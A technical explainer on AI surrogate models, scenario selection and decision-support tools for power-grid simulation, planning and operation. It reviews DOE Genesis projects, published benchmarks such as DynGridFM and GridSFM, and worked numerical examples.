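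PNNL aims to reach technology readiness level 4 in Phase I. On DOE's nine-level scale, adapted from NASA's, level 4 means that the basic components work together in a laboratory, usually in a rougher form than the final product. Tests in a realistic environment begin at level 5, and level 9 is a system in regular use. A successful Phase I would therefore produce a small laboratory prototype for selected cases. PNNL leaves larger models and harder tasks to Phase II.

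### Published tests of learned models

The largest speed-ups come from phasor simulation. In *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present DynGridFM, which extends the GridFM approach developed by Hendrik Hamann and others. They trained it on nine grids, then fine-tuned it on 400 simulations of a tenth grid with 140 buses. In *Can Time Series Foundation Models Serve as Surrogates for Power Systems*, Miguel, Leao and Feng (2026) at Siemens instead fine-tuned Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, on simulated load changes in a nine-bus system.

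Work on inverters has remained smaller in scale. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* (Qu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 72 EMT simulations of one inverter. *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2026) also models one inverter, but uses a simplified simulation that averages out its switching.

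| Test | Type of simulation | Size | Error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Phasor | 140 buses | Median normalised squared error of 0.064 | 924 times faster than one processor core |
| Miguel and colleagues | Phasor | 9 buses | 0.0004 per unit in voltage, 0.01 Hz in frequency | 563 times faster |
| Wang and colleagues | Averaged inverter | 1 inverter | 0.1% to 1.4% of the current's range | Not reported |
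| Qu and colleagues | EMT, filtered | 1 inverter | About 0.5% of the base current | 100 times fewer steps, running time not measured |
| Li and colleagues | EMT | 1 voltage wave | Plotted without a figure | 0.4 seconds for 64 cases of various kinds |
| *A Nested Heterogeneous Multiscale Framework* (no AI) | EMT | 390 buses | 0.57° in generator angle | 11 times faster |

With the usual definition of that measure, an error of 0.064 means that the typical error is its square root, about a quarter of the size of the movement being predicted. On the nine grids in its training, DynGridFM's typical error was between 3% and 10%. Zhao and colleagues expect more training cases to help. The grids they used contain only conventional generators, and they leave inverters to future work.

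The baselines also deserve some suspicion. Miguel and colleagues' conventional simulator took 20 seconds on nine buses, while Zhao and colleagues' took five seconds to simulate a longer period on 140 buses. A faster simulator would have made the 563-fold gain considerably smaller. Zhao and colleagues also compared DynGridFM, running many cases at once on a GPU, with a conventional simulator on 24 processor cores, assuming the cores shared the work perfectly. DynGridFM was then between 67 and 4,155 times faster, depending on the grid, and even a 67-fold gain would be very useful.

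Li and colleagues' model can't replace an EMT simulation by itself, because it needs the start of an event to predict the rest. In the EMT example, it received the first 60% of the record.

EMT training data will also take more computing time to generate. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 training simulations per grid. At five minutes each, that many EMT runs would take about a week on the system Almada and colleagues used, and SwiftFlow-EMT needs data from many network layouts. DOE can run the simulations in parallel on its computers, but a utility that wants to fine-tune the model on its own grid may find this expensive.

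A surrogate with far fewer trained parameters may be enough for some questions. Almada and colleagues studied faults in which equipment briefly disconnects one of a line's three phases. They kept a simple physical model of the grid's swings and fitted two numbers to EMT results: how strongly the damaged line still ties its two ends together, and how much random variation to add. Fitting these numbers brought the model much closer to EMT simulation, including on lines left out of the fitting. The model is meant to find the rare faults that overload distant equipment, so engineers can simulate those in detail.

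### Stiff equations and accumulating errors

Equations are stiff when they mix very fast and very slow changes. An inverter's current may settle in a tenth of a millisecond, while a generator swings for several seconds. Take a quantity that decays at a rate $\lambda$. The simplest solver, with a step of length $h$, calculates

$$x_{n+1} = (1 - \lambda h)\,x_n$$

If $\lambda$ is 10,000 per second, a step of 50 microseconds halves $x$ each time, so $x$ decays as it should. A step of 4 milliseconds multiplies $x$ by −39 each time, so it switches sign and grows without limit. More elaborate solvers remain stable with long steps, but they lose detail in the fast part.

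A neural differential equation can have the same problem. If it reproduces the fast changes accurately, its solver may need short steps again, losing much of the speed. Qu and colleagues avoided this by filtering the EMT waves and keeping one point per millisecond instead of 100. They also penalised the model during training when small disturbances would grow from one step to the next. Their model stayed stable over long runs, but the filtering removed most of the inverter's kilohertz resonance, so an engineer looking for that kind of oscillation would still need the original simulation. The training covered only balanced conditions, which exclude single-phase faults, the most common type on transmission systems.

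DynGridFM is stable by design because its internal state always decays. This prevents runaway errors, but it may also make growing oscillations harder to represent, and stability studies are done partly to find such oscillations. Zhao and colleagues kept unstable cases in their data but did not report accuracy on them separately.

Errors also build up when a model uses each output as the next input. Over 200,000 steps, a bias of 0.001% of normal voltage per step would add up to 200% if nothing corrected it. Wang and colleagues trained their model on chains of 20 steps to limit this. Without that training, the model's errors in simulating the inverter's main current reached 66% to 122% of the current's range, compared with about 0.2% or less for the full version. This comparison overstates the effect of accumulated errors, because the reduced version had also not been trained with the simulation's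 command signals.

Small voltage errors near a disconnection limit matter more in these simulations than in a power-flow estimate. If a data centre disconnects below 0.75 per unit and the model estimates 0.76 instead of 0.74, the simulated data centre wrongly stays connected. In Virginia, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage and set off the second, so one such mistake can make the rest of a simulation wrong. A useful test of SwiftFlow-EMT would measure how often it predicts the right disconnections.

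### Secret controls and missing settings

Manufacturers rarely disclose the software that controls their inverters. Planners can use a generic model instead, but the one for large solar plants in the West has between 45 and 75 parameters and more than 30 possible control configurations, according to Wang and colleagues. Several combinations of these settings may fit one recorded disturbance but predict the next one differently.

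A learned model can get around the secrecy by imitating an inverter from measurements at its terminals. Wang and colleagues tried this with recordings from a test rig that connects a real controller to a simulated circuit. Ten seconds of data cut the average error of their five-millisecond forecasts from 13% to 3%. However, ordinary recordings contain few severe faults, so they may be of little use for predicting when the inverter would shut down.

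The same model also transferred poorly to a nine-bus system. Without further training, it did worse than repeating the last measured value. After fine-tuning on 160 simulations, it usually did better than that, but often only slightly.

PNNL has built a free library of EMT models for data centres, with 30 components and six example systems. Ross (2026), in *EMT Modeling of Data Centers*, describes them as generic models for grid-level studies, unsuitable for studying faults inside a data centre. A planner cannot use them to find out which settings a particular site uses. Where the settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator tells planners to assume that a data centre disconnects if the voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect during the simulation. A surrogate trained on that assumption could mispredict how a particular site behaves, even if it reproduces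 the assumption perfectly.

NERC asked the industry in May 2026 to start collecting the real settings. NERC must also file its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December, but PJM expects the rules on staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances to come only in 2027.

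## Choosing which futures to plan for

The tools described so far test a grid that somebody has already designed. Long-term planners have to decide what to build without knowing future demand, weather, fuel prices or technology costs. They use a capacity expansion model, an optimisation model that chooses which plants and lines to build over years or decades. A detailed model can take hours or days to plan for a single future, so planners try only a few. Two Phase I projects, led by Arizona State University (ASU) and MIT, aim to choose those few futures better. ASU's main target amounts to a 2.5-fold speed-up. The 1,000-fold speed-up quoted for the MIT project applies only to its weather calculations.

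### What a capacity expansion model does

The planner supplies the existing plants and lines, hourly demand, hourly wind and sunshine, fuel prices, the cost of each possible investment, and limits such as the land available for solar farms. The model returns how much of each kind of plant, battery and line to build at each place, and an hourly schedule for running them. It looks for the lowest total of two costs:

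$$\min_{x}\; c^{\top}x + \sum_{\omega} h(x, \xi_\omega)$$

The vector $x$ lists the new capacity, and $c^{\top}x$ is its yearly cost. For each week $\omega$, $\xi_\omega$ holds the demand, weather and operating costs, and $h$ is the lowest cost of running the grid with the new capacity in place. A new line raises $c^{\top}x$ and may lower $h$.

*Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution* (Lee and Sun, 2025) presents CANOPI, the model that the MIT project will extend. Lee and Sun tested it on a 1,493-bus version of the Western grid, using one year of weather, 2023. A run took nearly eight hours on a 96-core computer.

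Much of that time goes on the N-1 rule, which creates 20 billion possible limits on line flows over the year. CANOPI starts with few of them and adds those that its trial plans violate, ending with 2.1 million. The run takes three and a half hours without any contingencies, and 31 minutes with an even simpler network model. But when Lee and Sun tested the resulting plans against the contingencies, they cost over 40% more than CANOPI's, even after a repair step added line capacity. A common shortcut, which counts only 70% of each line's rating, produced a plan that cost just 2.1% more than CANOPI's, a difference of $373 million a year.

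### Why planners run so few scenarios

Suppose a planner considers low, medium and high values for demand growth, gas prices, battery costs and plant retirements. That makes 81 combinations, and testing each against 30 weather years makes 2,430 scenarios. If each scenario takes eight hours to run, one machine would need 2.2 years to run them all. A hundred machines could finish in about eight days, but the planner would have to start again after every change to the inputs.

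Running each scenario separately also has a flaw that faster computers can't fix. Every run assumes the planner knows the future for certain, as Mantegna, Dimanchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Grid Planning in the Real World*. The invented costs below, in millions of dollars a year, show why this matters.

| Investment | Low demand | High demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
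| Small power plant | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Large power plant | 160 | 140 | 150 |
| Transmission line | 110 | 150 | 130 |

If the two futures are equally likely, the line is the best choice. It also has the lowest worst-case cost. But it is not the cheapest option in either future, so a planner who ran the model separately for each future would never see it recommended.

A stochastic model finds the line because it optimises one set of investments for all the futures together, weighted by their probabilities. According to Mantegna and colleagues, planners rarely use such models for anything except weather. Portland General Electric in Oregon is one of the few exceptions. The models are slow, and it is hard to defend a particular probability for a policy change or a new technology.

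Mantegna and colleagues propose a method that needs neither AI nor probabilities. Robust optimisation uses a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and minimises the cost of the worst case:

$$\min_{x}\left(c^{\top}x+\max_{u\in U} Q(x,u)\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the cost of later investments and operation when the uncertain quantities take the values $u$. The set $U$ limits how many of them can take bad values at once, since planning for all of them to do so would be needlessly expensive. The usual version of this problem is too hard to solve for a real grid. The team simplified it enough for an ordinary linear solver and applied it to a full-scale copy of California's planning model, where the results favoured building more transmission. The Genesis projects should compare their results with this method as well as with today's practice.

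### Arizona State's emulator and Bayesian network

Karen Fisher-Vanden's team at ASU plans to train an emulator to stand in for the whole capacity expansion model and estimate the best plan for each of thousands of scenarios. A Bayesian network would then help narrow the scenarios to a few representative ones to run through the full model. The case study is the Northeast, and the team intends to build on its partnerships with PJM and New York's grid operator.

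Another MIT group has a similar idea. Stauffer's *Helping power-system planners prepare for an unknown future* describes Macro, a planning model the group developed with Princeton and New York University. Energy Central reports that the group is working on an emulator that would test a policy in seconds, before the full model is used to check the result.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. In a small example, data-centre growth has a 40% chance of being high. Data centres increase demand for gas, so gas has a 60% chance of being expensive if growth is high and a 20% chance if growth is low. Arrows run from growth to the gas price, and from both to the outcome (whether the best plan includes a certain transmission line). The outcome is still uncertain when growth and the gas price are known, because the scenarios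 also differ in other ways, such as the weather.

| Data-centre growth | Gas price | Chance of this combination | Plans that include the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 24% | 90% |
| High | Low | 16% | 50% |
| Low | High | 12% | 40% |
| Low | Low | 48% | 10% |

The network multiplies the probabilities along the arrows:

$$P(D, G, L) = P(D)\,P(G \mid D)\,P(L \mid D, G)$$

In the first row, the chance of high growth ($D$), expensive gas ($G$) and the line ($L$) together is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$, or about 22%. Adding the other rows brings the total chance of the line to 39%. The planner can also work backwards from a plan to the conditions behind it. The first row accounts for 55% of plans with the line, and the last row accounts for 71% of plans without it, so those two combinations of growth and gas price are a sensible choice if there is time for only two full runs. Without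 the arrow from growth to gas price, the chance of high growth with expensive gas would appear to be 14% instead of 24%.

Planners and regulators can read and challenge such tables more easily than they can a neural network, and they may well challenge the 40%. The network behind the tables still needs probabilities for its starting conditions, so it doesn't avoid the difficulty that Mantegna and colleagues describe.

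PNNL's targets are for the method to need 60% less computing time for a result of the same quality, give 50% better quality in the same time, and be 30% more robust across repeated trials. The first target could mean replacing 100 full runs with 40, for example 30 to train the emulator and 10 for the chosen scenarios. That 2.5-fold gain is far below the 20- to 100-fold gain DOE wants for grid decisions, but more believable for a nine-month project. The other two targets are hard to interpret without a definition of quality or robustness. Better quality may mean getting closer to the plan that all the scenarios together would produce, since it can hardly mean halving the cost of the grid.

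### MIT's weather and demand scenarios

The MIT project, which Andy Sun leads, also covers the step before selection, where the scenarios come from. It uses diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to produce weather. During training, a program mixes each weather map $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As $t$ increases, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new map, the program starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. MIT plans to use the conditional version, in which the network also receives information to guide the result, such as a coarse weather map to which it adds local detail.

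PNNL will build similar models for demand at each bus and for power transfers between regions. An MIT model of the whole economy supplies the economic scenarios. Nathalie Voisin, the PNNL contact for the project, also leads FORESIGHT, a laboratory initiative on grid planning under uncertainty. PNNL says the initiative includes AI emulators of extreme weather and water conditions.

The 1,000-fold speed-up applies to measuring uncertainty in weather simulations, using a method from Michael Howland's group at MIT. Even if the method cut the weather work from 1,000 hours to one, each planning run with CANOPI would still take eight hours.

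Weather models contain parameters that are difficult to measure directly, such as how strongly turbulence mixes the air. Bayesian calibration finds the range of values that fits the observations, but it normally requires many simulations. *Accelerated Bayesian calibration and uncertainty quantification of RANS turbulence model parameters* (Michael Howland, 2025) uses machine learning to speed this up for a model of a single column of air. Measuring the wind through the full height of the turbulent layer near the ground reduced the uncertainty in key parameters by up to 84%. The calibrated model generally predicted new cases better than the same model with standard settings.

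*Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026), a later paper that uses code from the same laboratory, tests emulators of a widely used regional weather model. Their average error was at most 2.5% for wind speed and well below 1% for wind direction and temperature. These errors are small, but a turbine running below full power produces electricity roughly in proportion to the cube of the wind speed, so a 2.5% error in speed becomes an error of nearly 8% in electricity. The errors are also measured against the weather model, which has errors of its own.

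Howland and Saurabh Amin, who is also on the Genesis team, have already studied both of the project's regions. MIT's *For energy systems that power a reliable grid* (2026) describes their work with three colleagues on low-carbon grids in New England and Texas. Grids designed for past weather could have up to five times the energy shortfall by 2050, mostly because of runs of several days with little wind or sun. Planning for the future climate avoided much of this at little or no extra cost. It meant building more wind farms in west Texas, and more solar plants and power lines near New England's cities. The results apply to grids with far more wind and solar power than New England has today. Howland also said the detailed weather models take too much computing for grid operators' daily work, a problem the faster methods should solve.

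For the Genesis project, the team will extend CANOPI to cover several rounds of investment and the gas supply. Gas matters most in New England, where power plants and home heating compete for it in winter. The team will get help from advisers at both regions' grid operators, the utility National Grid, and two companies in the insurance business, Liberty Mutual and Verisk.

These additions will make CANOPI slower. Lee and Sun estimate that better conventional mathematics already cut its running time from about 61 hours to eight, a bigger gain than ASU expects from AI. The team now has to reduce the number of scenarios so that CANOPI can plan for many of them at once.

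### A wind model from Kentucky

The University of Kentucky's project, led by Sean Bailey with Brookhaven and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, concerns extreme wind. The team will use a physics-informed neural network. Like GENCO's, its training penalises violations of physical equations, presumably those of air flow. The network could add detail that regional weather models miss, such as gusts over a ridge. The force of wind on a tower grows with the square of its speed, so a gust of 40 metres per second exerts 78% more force than one of 30. A planner could use the local wind speeds to estimate which lines a storm would bring down, and add those failures to the scenarios.

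### Keeping the rare event in the set

Scenario compression replaces a large set of scenarios with a smaller one that leads to the same decision. If a line has to carry 60, 75, 82, 90 and 110 MW on five different days, the planner can keep only the 110 MW day and still choose the right line. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) uses the term "compression size" for the number of scenarios that must be kept, which is one in this example. When the compression size is small, the planner can guarantee an upper limit on the risk that the decision will fail in a new scenario, provided the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A changing climate makes that assumption less reliable.

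When two or more quantities are uncertain, the scenarios to keep are the outermost ones. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression*, plotted the scenarios for a dispatch problem as points and kept only the corners of the smallest convex shape around them. This gave a solution equivalent to the one from the full set, because a dispatch that satisfies linear limits at every corner can also satisfy them at the points in between. For rougher compression methods that might change the solution, they added a separate check of the risk from compression.

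Keeping only the scenarios at the corners of the set helps less in long-term planning. When scenarios include hourly weather at hundreds of places, they have so many dimensions that nearly every one is a corner, and few can be discarded. Planners also care about average cost, which depends on the ordinary scenarios too.

Most simple methods group similar scenarios and keep one from each group. Two January weeks can have almost the same average temperature and wind, even if in one the wind drops for three days while gas is short. A method that compares averages may group them together and drop the dangerous week. Amin's method for the MIT project is "decision cognizant", meaning it considers what each scenario implies for the decision. In its summary, PNNL describes the method as preserving risks "by construction".

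How much protection this gives depends on the measure of risk. *Resilience-driven Planning of Electric Power Systems Against Extreme Weather Events* (Poudyal, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2023) uses conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios, of which 95 have no shortfall, four have a shortfall of 10 GWh and one has a shortfall of 200 GWh. The average shortfall is only 2.4 GWh, but the average of the worst five is 48 GWh. If compression replaces the worst scenario with one that has no shortfall, the average of the worst five falls to 8 GWh. A planner therefore has to calculate the risk before discarding any scenarios.

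The original set may not contain the event either. Thirty years of weather have a 74% chance of missing a one-in-100-year event. A US Department of Energy presentation on the Western grid gives 800 simulated years as the minimum needed to capture the grid's weather risk, even if the climate doesn't change.

MIT also plans to use conformal prediction to separate uncertainty caused by the scenarios from uncertainty caused by the planning model. In its basic form, the method measures a model's errors on cases not used to train it. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest error gives a margin that should cover a new case at least 90% of the time. The cases outside the margin could still include every severe winter storm, because the guarantee is only an average over all conditions.

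ASU's approach relies on the emulator to identify the critical scenarios. If the emulator is trained mostly on ordinary years, it may underestimate an extreme one, much as GENCO predicted healthy voltages on a grid near collapse. The extreme year would then be left out of the scenarios run through the full model, so those runs would not reveal the mistake.

A better safeguard is to test the finished plan on the scenarios that compression removed. This takes much less computing time than planning for them, because the investments are already fixed and the computer only has to work out how to run the grid. Based on Lee and Sun's figures, testing one plan would take roughly 17 to 30 minutes per weather year, or 10 to 17 days for 800 simulated years on their machine. Making a separate plan for each year would take almost nine months. Any year with a serious shortfall could go back into the planning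 set, just as CANOPI adds the contingencies that its trial plans violate. The test would still miss storms that the weather generator never produces, and the few decades of records used to train a diffusion model contain very few of the worst storms.

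## Recommending dispatch, switching and restoration under uncertainty

Grid operators face much the same uncertainty about weather and demand as planners, who can spend months choosing plants and lines, but operators have to act within hours or minutes. Two Phase I projects, GRID-OPS-AI in Oklahoma and AURORA-AI in Alaska, aim to recommend actions to operators. A third, in Utah, would let data centres postpone work when the grid is short of power. The announcements for all three describe aims rather than results. Other teams have tested trained models on dispatch. These models are fast and, after fine-tuning, often come close to the lowest cost, but many of their answers break the grid's limits until a conventional solver corrects them.

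### Three operating decisions

*Dispatch*, the choice of which plants run and how hard, begins the day before because many plants take hours to start. If one of these is off overnight, it can't start in time to cover an unexpected shortfall at dawn.

*Switching* changes the network. On the three-bus grid described earlier, a 75 MW load sends 25 MW along the route through bus 2. If damage cuts the rating of the line between buses 1 and 2 to 20 MW, the operator can open that line. All 75 MW then takes the direct line, which can carry 80 MW, but a failure of the direct line would now black out bus 3.

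Local distribution networks are usually tree-shaped, with each street fed from one substation and open switches between neighbouring branches. Closing one switch and opening another moves a group of customers to a different substation. Twenty switches can be set in about a million ways, though most are useless or unsafe.

*Restoration* is largely a problem of choosing the order of repairs. Suppose a crew has two repairs to make after a storm. One takes an hour and reconnects 200 customers, and the other takes four hours and reconnects 1,000. Starting with the short repair results in 5,200 customer-hours without power, and starting with the long one results in 5,000. But if the long repair turns out to take six hours, the totals are 7,200 and 7,400, and the short repair should have come first. Reconnecting too many homes at once can also overload a line, because after a long winter outage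 all the heaters run at the same time.

### The trouble with a single forecast

Hamid Pouya, who leads GRID-OPS-AI, says these decisions still depend heavily on operators' experience and on "single-point forecasts" (Oklahoma State University, 2026). Such a forecast gives one number for, say, tomorrow's peak demand. Even if it is right on average, it can lead to a poor decision, because underestimates and overestimates rarely do equal harm.

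In the next example, demand for one hour is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110 MW. Power scheduled in advance costs $30 per MWh whether or not anybody uses it, and emergency power to cover a shortfall costs $200 per MWh.

| Power scheduled | Cost if demand is 90 MW | Cost at 100 MW | Cost at 110 MW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | $2,700 | $4,700 | $6,700 | $4,700 |
| 100 MW | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $3,667 |
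| 110 MW | $3,300 | $3,300 | $3,300 | $3,300 |

The best single forecast is 100 MW, but an operator who schedules exactly that pays 11% more on average than one who schedules 110.

Operators keep spare capacity ready to allow for uncertainty. A fixed reserve is crude, since it gives the same margin on a calm day as before a storm. It also doesn't help much with switching or restoration, where operators can't simply buy extra capacity.

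### Choosing an action when the probabilities are doubtful

If the operator knew the probability of each outcome, the stochastic models described in the previous section would give the best action. Usually the operator has only a limited record of similar days. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in the probabilities:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[c(x,\xi)\right], \qquad \mathcal{P}=\{P : d(P,\hat{P}) \le \varepsilon\}$$

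In this formula, $x$ is an action that the grid's limits allow, $\xi$ stands for the weather, demand and failures that follow, and $c$ is the resulting cost. $\hat{P}$ is the probability distribution in the observed data. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{P}$, where $d$ is some measure of how much two distributions differ. For each action, the inner step finds the distribution in the set that makes the expected cost highest. The outer step then picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

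The method becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation when $\varepsilon$ is zero, because it then treats the data as fully reliable. When $\varepsilon$ is very large, it optimises only for the worst possible outcome, as in the robust optimisation that Mantegna and colleagues applied to California.

Suppose an operator has two plans for tomorrow, with costs measured in, say, thousands of dollars. Plan A costs 100 in calm weather and 400 in a storm, and plan B costs 130 in calm weather and 200 in a storm. The table gives the expected costs.

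| Chance of a storm | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 115 | 133.5 |
| 13% | 139 | 139.1 |
| 20% | 160 | 144 |

If the chance is 5%, plan A has the lower expected cost. If it may be as high as 20%, the worst expected cost is 160 for A and 144 for B, so B is the robust choice. The choice switches from A to B just above 13%. Plan B protects against the higher chance, but if the true chance is 5%, it costs the operator 18.5 more on average than A.

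The choice therefore depends largely on how far the range should extend, which depends on the amount of data. One storm in 20 similar days and five storms in 100 both suggest a 5% chance, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 25% in the first case and only 11% in the second. The operator should therefore choose plan B with 20 days of records and plan A with 100.

The cost estimates have to be right too. If a storm under plan A costs 1,000 rather than 400, plan B is already better at a 5% chance of a storm. A utility with years of weather records may have seen only one or two storms bad enough to reveal such a cost, so it needs a good simulation of the grid as well as good statistics.

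In *Improved microgrid resiliency through distributionally robust optimization under a policy-mode framework*, Nazir, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) deal with an even shorter record, of attacks and equipment failures on a microgrid running without a connection to a larger grid. Their method lists the possible disruptions, predicts a probability for each, and uses distributionally robust optimisation to allow for the sparse data behind those predictions. They tested it in simulations of a modified 123-node distribution network.

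### GRID-OPS-AI and an Oklahoma cooperative

GRID-OPS-AI, whose full title includes "Distributionally Robust, Physics Informed, Safe AI", would apply the method at a working utility. Pouya's partners are Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Oklahoma Electric Cooperative and the technology company SkyHelm. Oklahoma Gas & Electric, a larger utility, supplies additional data.

Several AI models learn from a utility's historical and live data how the grid behaves and how uncertain its conditions are. When a decision comes up, the software weighs the options against a range of possible outcomes, recommends what to do and explains why in plain language. Pouya calls it "decision support, not autopilot", and the operator makes the final decision.

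A plain-language reason helps only if it reflects the calculation behind the recommendation. For the two plans above, the most useful reason would be that plan B is cheaper if the chance of a storm is more than 13%. An operator who has been watching the radar can judge whether a storm is that likely, but couldn't check a reason like "Plan B improves resilience."

The team will test the software inside SkyHelm's Adaptively Controlled Electric System (ACES), which the cooperative already uses to reroute power during major outages. ACES runs over the cooperative's own fibre network. Wall reports in *Powering Life's Essentials*, an article from the cooperative, that areas with ACES had 70% fewer outages over two years than areas without it. Across the whole system, which serves about 48,000 members, the average member was without power for 129 minutes in 2016 and 58.4 minutes in 2023.

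ACES isn't responsible for all of that. Over the same years, the cooperative also cut back trees and improved its lightning protection, and it says it reduced outage time per lightning strike by 90%. The 70% figure may also partly reflect where the cooperative installed ACES first. If those areas had newer lines or fewer trees, they would have had fewer outages anyway.

These figures make the planned comparison harder. Oklahoma State University says the team will measure cost, speed, reliability and resilience against current practice, which at this cooperative already includes automatic rerouting. A comparison with a utility that still sends crews out to operate switches by hand would overstate the AI's benefit. There may also be little to measure, because the average member had only 0.7 outages in 2023 and a nine-month project could easily include only a few big storms. The team could also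 replay old storms, but it would have to simulate what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

Dispatch may be the smallest part of the work at the cooperative, which is responsible for switching and restoration but gets its power from Western Farmers Electric Cooperative. Its dispatch decisions therefore probably concern batteries, local generators and flexible demand more than large plants.

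### Isolated grids in Alaska

Alaska has more than 200 remote microgrids, none of which can rely on a neighbouring grid when something goes wrong. If a 1 MW customer suddenly disconnects from a microgrid with 5 MW of demand, the microgrid loses a fifth of its load. By comparison, PJM lost less than 4% of its load in the record disconnection of data centres in Virginia.

AURORA-AI has a $725,000 award (Bult-Ito, 2026, *UAF leads AI project to strengthen Alaska's rural power grids*). The University of Alaska Fairbanks leads the project, and its partners include Colorado State University and Cordova Electric Cooperative. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has a supporting role, according to NLR's *Genesis Mission* page.

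The team plans to combine detailed utility data with digital twins, which are simulated copies of particular grids. The software would forecast demand, detect abnormal conditions, work out the best use of generators and batteries, and help operators make decisions in real time. The team expects better forecasts and lower diesel consumption, but Bult-Ito gives no target for either.

In Cordova, diesel use depends partly on forecasts. The town's Power Creek plant is a run-of-the-river hydroelectric system, so its output depends on the river's flow at the time. If the operator expects too much water, the town needs a diesel generator at short notice, but keeping one on as a precaution means running it for hours without needing it. A battery can cover the minutes it takes to start the generator, so a good forecast of river flow and demand could let the operator leave it off more often. Small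 data centres, which Bult-Ito lists among the new loads on such grids, would make demand harder to predict.

### Moving data-centre work to another hour

Some computing can wait, such as the training of an AI model, which a company can pause for an hour more easily than it can delay answers to customers. Rohan Basu Roy at the University of Utah leads a project, "Dispatchable Data Centers", to use this flexibility. It aims to cut data centres' energy use at times of high demand with little loss of performance, according to the University of Utah's *U researchers selected for multiple DOE Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

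The University of Utah's Price College of Engineering describes three AI agents. A sensing agent estimates the cost of each computing job, a scenario agent models possible grid conditions, and a planning agent chooses a response within set limits. A fourth program, the orchestrator, coordinates them, records what happened, and retrains all three on the results. The partners include Argonne National Laboratory, the utility PacifiCorp, and the chip companies NVIDIA and Micron.

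A field test in Phoenix, in which the local utility, Salt River Project, took part, suggests that the basic idea works. Software from Emerald AI cut the power draw of a 256-GPU cluster by about a quarter for three hours, with little effect on performance, according to Particle.news' *Data Centers Prove They Can Support the Grid as AI Load Soars*, which summarises a study in *Nature Energy*. A cluster of that size probably draws well under a megawatt, so the test doesn't show how a whole data centre would respond.

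Cutting demand by a quarter may also be too little. On the three-bus grid, the N-1 rule leaves room for only 5 MW of new load, so the 15 MW data centre would have to shed two-thirds of its demand after a line failure. With a cut of one quarter, the largest data centre that could connect is 6.7 MW. A data centre would also need to hold the cut for as long as the line was out, which could be days.

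Postponed computing also adds to demand later. A 100 MW data centre that cuts a quarter of its load for three hours postpones 75 MWh of computing. If it catches up over the next five hours, it draws an extra 15 MW during that time. Many data centres following the same price signal could create a new peak, which Roy's scenario agent would have to account for.

### Cheap dispatches that break the limits

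*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) reports an outside test of GridSFM, the foundation model for finding the cheapest dispatch. The test ran 500 cases on each of two artificial grids, one modelled on Texas (2,000 buses) and the other on South Carolina (500 buses). The cases included changes in load, outages and reduced line ratings. The baseline was Ipopt, a standard solver, whose solutions balanced power to within 0.001 MW at every bus and overloaded no lines.

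In the table, the cost gap is the median difference from Ipopt. The mismatch is the median real-power mismatch at the worst bus in each case.

| Grid and fine-tuning | Cost gap | Worst mismatch | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, none | 5.4% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas, 100 cases | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24% |
| Texas, 1,000 cases | 1.4% | 56 MW | 18% |
| South Carolina, none | 46% | 325 MW | 100% |
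| South Carolina, 100 cases | 8.6% | 59 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina, 1,000 cases | 1.1% | 56 MW | 100% |

After 100 training cases for Texas, nearly a quarter of GridSFM's solutions overload a line, and the power balance at the worst bus is typically off by 89 MW. Its cost gap is only 0.44%, compared with 2.2% for the DC version of the problem, but cost is a weak test because a dispatch that generates too little power is also cheaper.

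Two details of the test make the result less damning. Kemabonta and colleagues used GridSFM's own estimates of voltages and angles, where small errors cause large mismatches. On the three-bus grid, an error of 0.01 radians in one angle changes the flow on a line by 10 MW. The design that Bhan and colleagues describe leaves most voltages and all the angles to a conventional power-flow calculation. This removes that kind of error, but the calculation can still reveal overloaded lines. The count of overloads is also strict because it treats slight and severe overloads alike. One of the conventional solvers in the test slightly exceeded a line rating in 99% of the South Carolina cases. But GridSFM's median answer there overloaded 32 lines, even after 1,000 training cases.

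An operator could still use GridSFM's answer as a conventional solver's first guess, which is called a warm start. In the outside test, warm starts from the fine-tuned model made Ipopt 1.55 times faster on South Carolina and 1.12 times faster on Texas, though the Texas gain was too small to rule out chance. Starting from the DC solution worked about as well, making Ipopt 1.48 and 1.17 times faster. Without fine-tuning, GridSFM's guesses made Ipopt almost four times slower on South Carolina.

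Those gains leave out the time GridSFM takes to produce its guess. For Texas, the warm start cut the median solving time by about one second, from 6.63 to 5.66 seconds. GridSFM took 1.32 seconds on the same shared machine, so the whole process took longer than using Ipopt alone. A GPU would produce the guess much faster.

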